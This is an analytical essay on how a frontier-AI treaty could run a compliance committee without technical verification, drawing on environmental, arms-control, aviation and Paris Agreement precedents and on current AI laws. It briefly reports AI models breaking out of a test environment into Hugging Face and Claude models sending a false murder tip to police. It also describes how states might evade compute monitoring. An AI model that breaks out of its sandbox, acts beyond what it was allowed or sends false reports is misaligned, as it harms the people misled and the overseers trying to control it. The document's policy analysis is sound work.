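# Designing treaty compliance review for AI without technical verification

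## What a treaty compliance committee does, and why an AI treaty might need one

A treaty compliance committee is a standing body that examines whether states meet their obligations under a treaty. Environmental treaties have had such committees since the early 1990s, covering subjects from ozone-depleting chemicals to public access to environmental information. Members read governments' reports, question the governments about them, and record whether a state has met its obligations. Some committees can offer only advice and help, while others can also impose penalties.

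A treaty on frontier AI would raise the same question of how states can hold one another to a promise. Suppose a group of states agrees to supervise their frontier developers, meaning the companies and state laboratories that train the most capable AI models. Each government can send officials into the companies on its own territory, but not into those in other member states. A training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, happens inside closed data centres, where no outside body can yet reliably observe it. Engineers are working on technical verification, the direct checking of computing facilities and training runs by inspection, sensors or hardware, but a treaty signed soon would have to do without most of it. Its members would depend on each other's word and on what a committee could learn from documents, interviews and complaints.

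Such a treaty could impose heavy duties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published by researchers and campaigners since 2023. Most would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The paper also proposes its own treaty, which would require audits of models, information security and company governance above a threshold, and would let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development when the risk is unacceptable. Part of the case for a treaty is that states acting alone may neglect safety to keep up with competitors. That pressure would continue after the treaty was signed, and any state that felt it would have a reason to supervise its companies less strictly than it had promised.

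### Compliance, implementation and effectiveness

Lawyers and political scientists distinguish between implementation, compliance and effectiveness. Implementation is what a state does at home to carry out a treaty, such as passing a statute, setting up a regulator and paying for staff. Compliance is whether the state's conduct matches its obligations. Effectiveness is how well the treaty addresses the problem that led states to write it. States can implement a treaty and comply with it without solving that problem. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) gives the example of the whaling convention, whose parties complied fully with the quotas set by its commission. The whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

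For AI, the gap would probably be between the law a state passes and the training runs its companies carry out. Chayes and Chayes point out that many modern treaties bind states but aim to change the behaviour of private actors, as when a government promises to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations and cars by 30 per cent. The government may be in compliance once it has passed the law and issued the regulations, while the emissions may still depend on many further steps. A state could likewise license every frontier developer, collect every form on time and approve every training run that a company submitted. A committee that checked compliance might find nothing wrong, but whether anybody was safer would depend on what the treaty required the regulator to look for, which the drafters decide before the committee meets.

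### Why environmental treaties set up committees

Under international law, a state injured by another's broken promise can take it to court, but this remedy fits environmental treaties badly. A lawsuit makes sense when a factory in one country poisons a river in the next, because there is a victim who can claim damages. When a country keeps making chemicals that thin the ozone layer, the harm is spread across all countries, and no single government suffers enough to pay for a lawsuit and risk goodwill over it. Retaliating in kind is no better, because a state that responds by producing the same chemicals damages the ozone layer further and mostly hurts states that have complied.

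International tribunals also generally need the consent of both sides to settle a treaty dispute, as Chayes and Chayes note, and many disagreements never take the form of one state against another. The International Court of Justice decided an average of about one contentious case a year during the Cold War, and the 13 cases before it in 1995 were a record, according to a 1998 review of compliance research by the political scientist Simmons.

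A committee avoids some of these problems. It can look at a case even when there is no victim, and the state has already accepted the procedure by joining the treaty. The usual aim is to bring the state back into compliance, so nobody has to prove an injury or put a value on it. However, a committee has less authority than a court, because its conclusions generally do not bind a state as a court's judgment does.

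It is debatable how far the comparison applies to AI. Some of the dangers that worry advocates of a treaty, such as a model escaping its developer's control, would affect everyone, as ozone loss does, and a victim might appear only when it was too late for a claim. But great powers also compete over AI, and the Cold War rivals readily accused each other. Year after year, the US government charged the Soviet Union with violating arms control treaties, and Chayes and Chayes regard nearly all of those charges as contestable. An AI treaty could likewise lead to too many accusations, with no respected way to sort the sound ones from the rest. Sorting them would be a different job from the one a committee has under the environmental treaties, but possibly just as useful.

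### The five parts of a compliance procedure

Compliance procedures differ a good deal in tone and severity, but each of them has to settle the same five matters.

1. The duty is what the treaty obliges a Party to do, a Party being a state, or the European Union, that has joined the treaty. In an AI treaty the central duty would be an oversight duty: to supervise frontier developers within the Party's jurisdiction.
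2. Information is the material from which an outsider could tell whether the Party has done it. Most of it comes from the Party's own reports, which technical specialists may examine in an expert review.
3. The trigger is the act that opens a case, together with the person or body entitled to perform it. This may be another Party, the treaty's secretariat or the Party in difficulty itself. Under some treaties a member of the public can do it, by sending the committee a complaint that lawyers call a communication.
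4. Findings are the committee's written conclusion on whether the Party has complied. Often they go on to the Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of all Parties, which may adopt them in a decision. That step is endorsement.
5. The consequence is what follows for the Party. A facilitative body answers a breach with advice, dialogue and help. An enforcement body can declare a breach and attach a set penalty to it.

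A weakness early in the list undermines the later items. Suppose a treaty requires an outside firm to audit every large training run. If the treaty does not define "large", the committee cannot decide whether a country has complied. If the treaty defines it but the regulator keeps the audits confidential, the committee cannot review them. And if the committee can review the audits but only governments can open a case, an engineer who knows that an audit was a sham cannot raise this with the committee.

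Gillenwater (2010), in *The Treaty Compliance Challenge*, writes with the climate treaties in mind and divides a compliance system into monitoring, determination of compliance, enforcement and dispute resolution. He adds that most states will insist on reporting about themselves, which makes the credibility of their reports a central concern. The political scientist Dai cites an exception, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the treaty organisation carries out its own routine and special inspections. Without comparable inspections, an AI treaty would depend more on the duty and the trigger, which Gillenwater does not list separately. A case will come to light only if the treaty requires something that leaves a record and somebody who knows the record can come forward.

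### Why states break treaties

The right consequence depends on why states fail to comply, and two papers from the 1990s set out the main positions. Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to comply with their treaties. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, because they argue that nobody can show by counting whether states generally keep their treaties or keep them only when it suits them. For example, there is no clear way to score Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They choose this assumption because they think it is more useful for improving compliance, and they give reasons why it is plausible. Officials have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every commitment, so ministries follow the rule by default. States need not join treaties that go against their interests, and long negotiations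 shape what they take those interests to be. Governments also feel some obligation to obey law that they have accepted.

On these premises, deliberate cheating is rare, and most apparent breaches have other causes, such as ambiguity. In the 1980s the US Congress insisted that tests of space-based missile defences respect the traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which ruled out tests of "components". A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each planned test against intricate, secret internal rules. It concluded that the items did not count as components, usually because of power limits or other design features that the testers knew about but outsiders could not necessarily observe. The administration held that it had complied, but Chayes and Chayes doubt that it would have accepted the same argument from the Soviet Union. If a national regulator cleared a training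 run under classified criteria, the other Parties to an AI treaty would similarly be unable to check the decision against the rules.

Lack of capacity is another cause of noncompliance. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their yearly consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries without the knowledge or staff to do it. Rich states can lack capacity too. UN inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control exports should have been greatest. The last cause is delay. When a treaty requires large social or economic changes, many states will be out of compliance at any given moment, including those that are making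 progress towards it.

Chayes and Chayes therefore favour clearer rules, technical and financial help, more time, and a forum where states can explain themselves. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They also think a treaty can survive some non-compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. They expect less tolerance where each state relies heavily on the others' performance, as it would under an AI treaty if one badly supervised laboratory could endanger everyone.

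Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high and punishment is rare, but dispute the inference that enforcement matters little. In their analogy, a school board member counts wrong notes at concerts, finds as few in the district that has cut rehearsals as in the one that has not, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has missed that the under-rehearsed orchestras chose easier pieces. States may likewise be choosing treaties that are easy to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

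They connect depth to punishment with a model of two states that each gain from high tariffs of their own and lose from the other's. If one cheats on an agreed cut, the other suspends cooperation for a number of periods, T. Cheating does not pay as long as

G ≤ B × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ),

where G is the extra gain from one period of cheating, B is the benefit of the treaty that the cheat loses in each period of punishment, and δ is the weight that a state puts on the next period compared with this one. As the agreed cut grows, G rises faster than B, so a deeper treaty needs a longer punishment. With tariffs that start at 100 per cent and δ at 0.95, a 5 per cent cut needs two periods of punishment. At 37.19 per cent even permanent punishment is only just enough, and no threat of this kind will hold up a deeper cut.

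The model depends on each state being able to see the other's tariff, a condition that matters a great deal for AI. Punishment deters only if the injured state knows that a breach has occurred. If a government can hide a breach, the expected penalty shrinks with the chance of discovery, and a severe penalty may deter less than a mild one that is likely to be imposed. The followers of Chayes and Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, also value transparency, so both approaches are weaker when nobody can inspect a training run.

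Downs and colleagues propose two tests to decide between the two views. The first is to look for deep treaties that work without enforcement. If the managerial school is right, there should be many. In arms control they find mostly shallow ones. The second Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, for instance, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Trade and European integration did become deeper, but enforcement became stronger too. The agreements at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, because they made real cuts with no penalties attached. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so comparing its behaviour then with its earlier behaviour means little. This explanation fits the strategic arms treaty of 1991 better than the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1987. But the 1987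 treaty included intrusive on-site inspections, so it is hard to use as a precedent for an agreement that would have none.

The second test is to ask why breaches occurred. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent, which is difficult to blame on vague wording or a lack of skill. Breaches of world trade rules came mostly from governments that wanted to please domestic industries. Oil tankers are the most instructive case, because both sides cite them as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, states limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. They then began to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school attributes this to the new rule being easy to check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now also turn away or detain a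 ship without the right certificate, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day. Since both changes happened together, the case cannot show which one improved compliance.

Neither side has anything close to a random sample, and Downs and colleagues concede that their own examples are not typical. The first years of an AI treaty would help show which side is right about it. If breaches were concentrated among states with small, inexperienced regulators and stopped once help arrived, that would support Chayes and Chayes. If well-staffed governments broke the rules whenever a leading national company stood to lose a race, that would support Downs and colleagues. Both seem likely to happen, under different duties of the same treaty. A willing state can easily name a regulator and file a yearly report, and help is the sensible response to a lapse. A duty to halt a training run that a rival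 might then complete is about as deep a commitment as a state can make, and it would be rash to rely on help alone to secure compliance.

### AI diplomacy at the end of 2026

Governments have often discussed international rules for AI but have not yet agreed on any that would need a compliance committee. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

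On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and for shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States and China did not join. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports interest in Brussels in a global deal after the American midterm elections.

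The nearest thing to an existing AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It does not yet bind anyone, though it is sometimes described as the first binding AI treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026, and 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs all three of those.

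Even in force, the convention would reach few training runs. Article 3 excludes national defence, lets Parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". Each Party must report to a Conference of the Parties, and each designates its own domestic oversight bodies. The convention has no standing committee to examine whether a Party has complied, and no treaty now in force has one for overseeing frontier developers.

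## Write duties that can be checked from records

The duties a treaty can usefully impose depend on what its members can find out about one another. Outsiders can already learn a good deal about the size of a country's AI industry, because satellites photograph data centres under construction and large investments in chips and power supply are hard to hide. It is much harder to observe what the chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states have no reliable access to the details of computations in each other's data centres. Spies and hackers sometimes obtain important parts of this information, but not consistently enough to support a treaty.

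### What outsiders can learn about a training run

The Oxford report sorts possible agreements by whether states could verify them today and whether they could after five years of serious effort. In its assessment, states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project. They could not yet verify rules for computations in data centres, which an oversight duty ultimately concerns, but they could after five years. Rules for AI-enabled weapons would be hard to verify even then.

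Some checks need only permission to enter data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting almost at once to count the chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. Checking a chip's location remotely needs better hardware. A chip can answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. However, a well-equipped state might extract the secret key that identifies the chip and let another device answer in its place.

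Inspectors can know where every chip is and still not know what the chips have computed. Under a proposed method called compute accounting, the data centre logs every job, and inspectors rerun a sample on a computer that both sides trust. The operator then argues that the remaining unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

A data centre with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10²⁵ operations uses about 6.9 million of them, so the operator has to account for more than 92 per cent of its chip-hours to rule out such a run. If the government could spread the run over five centres of the same size, each would have to account for more than 98 per cent. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to try this, possibly with sites of only about 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small facilities.

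Testing another country's model is difficult for different reasons. Inspectors must know that the model they are testing is the one in use, and hardware that runs only code approved by both sides could help them confirm this. They also need tests that measure the right things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, noted in its March 2026 *Summary* that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

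Neither group concludes that verification is infeasible. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst on several points, for instance that developers can split training over many small sites with little loss, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty must also cover. They still describe two designs that might work. In both, equipment at the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the content of some data without revealing it. The operator later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured, and proves that it matches the string. An agreed program then checks the data against the rules, and only the result leaves the building. One design uses security features already in some leading chips, while the other needs new devices in the network equipment. Engineers might build these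 devices within months, but the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are unknown.

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful mainly because access can often substitute for technology. They also expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. But they say most of the methods they review need years of research first, and the optimism in both reports depends on political will. Drafters could leave room for inspections and hardware later, but a committee would have to be able to check the first duties from documents and testimony.

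### From "oversee" to duties that leave records

A duty that a committee can check specifies who must act, what they must do, by when, and which document will show that they did it. For incidents, the treaty might require the developer to notify the regulator in writing within 72 hours, the regulator to record its response within 30 days, and the Party to send the committee a dated list of these notifications and responses every six months. A committee could do little with a general duty on each Party to oversee its frontier developers effectively, because the government would describe its efforts, its critics would call them inadequate, and neither side could point to a missed date or a missing document.

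A government can falsify a list as easily as it can write a vague report, so a list is more useful if someone outside the ministry has information that could expose a false entry. The table applies this test to six duties that together would form a reasonable minimum of oversight.

| Duty | Record it produces | Who could contradict the record | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain a regulator with legal powers, staff and a budget | Statute, accounts, staff numbers, log of inspections and information requests | National auditors, members of parliament, former officials | Whether the staff understand what they read; private political pressure on them |
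| Register every developer above a computing threshold | Dated register of developers and planned training runs | Chip suppliers, cloud companies, other states' intelligence services | Secret projects; runs split up to stay below the threshold |
| Test models before release | Test plan, results, the regulator's written decision | Independent evaluators; researchers who test the released model | Models that stay inside the company; dangers that the tests miss |
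| Report incidents by a deadline | Time-stamped notice and the regulator's response | Victims, employees, journalists | Incidents that nobody has noticed |
| Protect whistleblowers | Statute, reporting channel, yearly count of reports and outcomes | Employees, their lawyers, employment courts | People who stay silent because they distrust the protection |
| Impose penalties for breaches | Decision, proof of payment, appeal file | The penalised company, its competitors, courts | Cases that the regulator chose not to open |

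Secret projects are the most serious gap. A developer that never registers will file no test results or incident reports, so reviewers can't tell from the register that it exists. Chip sales records or an employee could reveal it, so complaints by insiders matter more under an AI treaty than under most environmental treaties.

Numbers are also hard to interpret without context. If a regulator reports no penalties for three years, the developers it oversees may have complied fully, or it may not have inspected them. The committee could tell which by asking how many inspections the regulator made, how many breaches it found and what it did about each.

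Drafters can also choose the wrong record. In early December 2026, six American companies agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could meet its terms by signing a contract with an auditor, without any audit taking place. A treaty should require the audit report, a statement of what the auditor could and could not examine, and the regulator's reply. Even then, companies and ministries will learn to produce the documents the committee wants, including some with no substance.

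### Duties already in force

Several jurisdictions already impose parts of this list. The European Union has the fullest set. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most of its duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to file their algorithms with the authorities if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how much computing was used.

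Testing duties differ just as much. The EU requires providers of the largest models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests meant to provoke dangerous behaviour. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. China requires a security assessment before a covered service opens to the public, and much of that assessment concerns the content the model produces.

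The AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for providers turns this into deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. SB 53 allows fifteen days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents set deadlines as short as one hour for operators of critical infrastructure. But those rules were written for network attacks and failures, and would often not cover a model's misconduct.

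SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report it, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has opened its own confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Chinese measures let users complain about a service but contain no comparable protection for insiders.

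The penalties vary widely. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under the Chinese measures, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service.

A treaty could build on these laws, but they share a gap. The European duties attach to models that a provider places on the market, and the Chinese measures exempt developers that offer nothing to the public in China. A powerful model that a company uses only for its own research could escape both. SB 53 partly covers this case by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the Party to a treaty would be the United States,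 not California, and federal arrangements rest largely on an accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary.

### From a law on the books to working supervision

The European case also shows that enforcement can lag behind the law. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Whether the Act required OpenAI to report it is debatable, since the Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death,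 damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

In September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Some evidence supports this. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A treaty committee could use these records of supervision, but better evidence would be a file showing that the Office found a fault, ordered a correction and later checked that the company had made it.

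National governments have been slower. EU member states had until August 2025 to set up supervision under the Act, but by March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service cited by 高. A committee that only read statutes would miss such delays. Reviewing laws is useful, and the wildlife trade treaty CITES has done it for decades, but reviewers also have to check what officials do with the law.

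### Aviation audits and the certification of jurisdictions

Civil aviation has the most developed system for checking whether states supervise their companies. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state certifies its own airlines, and other states accept the certificates if the issuing state applies the agreed minimum standards. Since the 1990s the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has audited whether states apply those standards. Its auditors mainly examine the authority that supervises the airlines. They check whether the state has an aviation law, detailed regulations, a funded authority, qualified inspectors and technical guidance for them. They also check whether the authority licenses operators properly, monitors them and gets safety problems fixed.

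The state answers several hundred standard questions and supplies documents. Auditors then visit, interview officials and pull files. If an airline has a certificate, its file should show who inspected it, what problems they found and how the airline fixed them. An authority scores badly if its files are empty, even if its regulations are excellent. States have tended to score worst on qualified staff, surveillance and resolving problems, which cost more than a statute.

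A bad audit result can cost a country's airlines business. In 2015 ICAO publicly flagged a "significant safety concern" about how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017.

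*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a similar system for AI. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for oversight and certify whole jurisdictions, leaving governments to regulate their own companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions or were made using it. They could also withhold inputs such as specialised chips from those jurisdictions. If a government neglected supervision, its companies would lose foreign customers, much as Thai airlines lost routes because of Thailand's neglect.

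The auditing half of this proposal suits a compliance committee well. ICAO's questions about inspectors and files would need few changes for an AI regulator, and auditors could answer many of them without examining a model. The trade half is harder to copy. An airline that cannot land abroad loses business immediately, whereas American and Chinese developers have huge home markets, and countries that depend on their models would hurt themselves by refusing them. Customs officers also cannot easily stop a model that users download. The proposal does not cover military AI.

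Even good supervisors can fail in ways that an audit of their procedures would not reveal. The US Federal Aviation Administration, one of the world's most experienced aviation regulators, approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would probably rely on developers' expertise at least as heavily, and its mistakes might not lead to anything as obvious as a crash.

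### Comparing the sources of evidence

A committee without inspectors would have to rely mostly on documents written by other people, who differ in how much they know and how much they stand to lose by disclosing it. A government's own report is indispensable because only the regulator can list what it received and decided, but the government is also the party under review. Expert reviewers can test the report by asking for a sample of the underlying files, comparing totals from year to year and questioning the officials who compiled them. Teams of specialists did this for national emissions inventories under the Kyoto Protocol. Reviewers can find gaps and contradictions, but they may miss false records that are consistent with each other.

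Developers know the most about their models but also have the strongest commercial reasons to present them well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how the company produces a system card, which documents a model's abilities and tests, with each release, and a risk report every three to six months. These documents contain more detail than any regulator has published. Even when they are self-serving, they are useful to a committee because they commit the company to dated claims that employees and outside researchers can dispute.

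Independent evaluators can reduce the bias. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Anthropic's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible", and the company also released a review by METR, an outside evaluation group. But a reviewer invited by the company sees what the company agrees to show, and may worry about being invited again. A treaty could require the regulator to choose the evaluator and set the minimum access, and require the evaluator to send its report to the regulator and the company at the same time.

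Courts and parliaments can obtain information that nobody volunteers. After the 737 MAX crashes, a congressional committee collected internal documents and found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about a flight-control system from the regulator. The break-in at Hugging Face has reportedly already prompted a lawsuit against OpenAI.

Lawsuits of this kind may bring out company records and sworn testimony, but usually years after the event and sometimes under seal. Court files will therefore be more useful to a committee for judging whether a regulator has reported honestly in the past than for catching a current breach.

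The committee learns most by comparing these sources. Suppose a Party reports that its regulator reviewed a model's safety tests before release. The developer's system card should name the version tested, the evaluator's report should be dated before the release, and the regulator's log should show when the results arrived. A government that invented the review would need the company and the evaluator to support the false account.

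### A test case: Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one case, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police were notified nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable.

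Whether the company's notice was late depends on the length of the deadline and the date it runs from. Nine days would meet California's deadline of fifteen days from discovery but miss a 72-hour deadline. If the fifteen days ran from the event itself, the notice would have been 66 days late. California's deadline probably did not apply anyway, because SB 53 applies it only to much graver events, such as a loss of control that causes injury. A treaty that copied SB 53's definition would exclude minor incidents that might show a regulator that a company's monitoring is slow.

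A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also rewards companies for not looking, because a developer that searches less will have less to report and a cleaner record. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, about an earlier disclosure by the company, observes that Europe's reporting duties begin only when a company knows of an incident, and that finding out is expensive. The treaty could counter this incentive with a separate duty to search. For example, it might require developers to review the logs of models with internet access every month and record the date, scope and result of each review. An effective monthly review would have found the Philadelphia tip by mid-August. Monthly reviews would be expensive, so drafters might limit the duty to the largest developers.

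The case also shows the limits of outside records. The police could confirm that their website received the tip at 11:27 that night. They could not have raised the alarm, because their system marked the tip as spam and no investigator saw it. The discovery date rests on what Anthropic told the police, and a committee that doubted it would need the company's internal messages or an employee's testimony. Anthropic's report did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A committee would need a confidential way to learn the names before it could ask the organisations for their accounts.

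In a treaty procedure, the United States would be the Party answering for all this. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that officials responded by declaring incident notification "not optional" for all AI companies, without making clear what would happen to a company that failed to notify. The committee could ask which law imposes the duty, how many days it allows, which office receives the notices and what that office did with this one. If the government could produce only a press statement and a voluntary memorandum, the committee would have grounds to find the oversight duty unmet, even if Anthropic had reported the tip the next morning.

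## Help a state that falls short: the Paris Agreement committee

The compliance committee of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, is purely facilitative, meaning that it helps Parties comply and does not punish them. Each Party writes its own climate plan, officially a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. Parties do not set emissions targets for one another. The committee can therefore hold governments to little except their duties to file documents and attend discussions.

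### Members and mandate

Article 15 of the agreement creates the committee and requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It has 12 members and 12 alternates, as EnviroNews Nigeria (2025) reported. Two members come from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the small island states and one from the least developed countries. They serve as experts, though their regional groups nominate them. The rules the Parties adopted in 2018 forbid the committee from imposing penalties or settling disputes, a deliberate break with the earlier Kyoto Protocol.

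According to C2ES, an American think tank on climate policy, a case can begin in four ways. A Party can refer itself. The committee can open a case without a Party's consent if that Party has failed to file something or to take part in a required discussion. It needs the Party's consent to look into serious inconsistencies in the Party's data. It can also examine problems that many Parties share. Other governments and members of the public cannot start a case.

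The rules define these failures narrowly. A Party must have a climate plan in the public registry and submit a new one when it is due. It must file a transparency report every two years on its emissions and progress, although the poorest countries and small island states may do so at their discretion. Developed countries must also report on the climate finance they have given and expect to give. Every Party must take part in a peer discussion, in which other governments question it about its progress.

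If a Party fails to meet one of these duties, the committee must open a case. Other governments then don't have to accuse the Party themselves, which they may be reluctant to do when they need its vote or trade.

### What the committee may not judge

The same rules say that these cases will not address the content of a plan or report, so even a weak plan settles the matter for the committee. Argentina, for example, submitted its new plan on 6 November 2026, according to Openclimatedata's *NDCs Argentina*. That was 21 months after the deadline and three days before the COP31 climate summit opened in Antalya. *Falta de ambición* (Avramow, 2026) reported that the plan loosened the country's limit on emissions and that critics found it unambitious.

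Many governments oppose new guidance on what national climate plans should contain. At Antalya, the European Union, Britain and the small island states asked for guidance that would make future plans quantifiable and comparable. China, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that plans needed no new features, and Egypt objected that nobody had defined what it means for a plan to be "aligned" with 1.5°C of warming. Chatterjee (2026), in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, reports that various developing countries wanted to conclude the discussion in Antalya, while developed countries wanted to resume it in June 2027.

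The committee comes closest to questions of substance when a Party's transparency reports contain "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules. Expert reviewers examine each report, and the committee may take up the problems they find only if the Party consents. Before its meeting in March 2026, the committee distributed 24 expert reviews at random among its members to examine, and they concluded that they needed training and criteria. By July they had received the training and had 43 reviews, but they had not agreed on what makes an inconsistency significant or persistent. It may be hard to call any error persistent before the second round of reports, which is due at the end of 2026.

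A more basic problem with the finance reports is that developed countries must forecast future climate finance, but the treaty does not list those countries. The UN climate secretariat's *Report on the 13th meeting of the PAICC* (UNFCCC, 2025) records that some committee members would use a Party's classification of itself in its transparency report, while others would use a list from the parent convention of 1992. The committee had not settled the question by July 2026, so it could not say which countries were late. An AI treaty would invite the same dispute if it imposed duties on "states with frontier developers" and left its committee to decide which states those were.

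### One case from deadline to closure

The committee does not name the Parties it deals with, but its reports contain enough detail to follow one Party's case. The deadline for new plans passed in February 2025. The secretariat keeps the registry and tells the committee at each meeting which Parties have filed. In April 2025 the committee opened cases on the late Parties, and the secretariat notified each government's contact point and asked for an explanation.

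This Party asked to consult the committee, as any Party with an open case may do. They spoke by video at the meeting that ended on 2 October 2025. The committee later explained that it had no money for in-person consultations. The Party submitted its plan in the following months. In March 2026 the committee declared the matter resolved and asked the secretariat to inform the government.

Three other Parties had video consultations at the same meeting and were less successful. In July 2026, the committee was still looking for ways to help them. A fifth Party had asked for a consultation but never confirmed it would attend.

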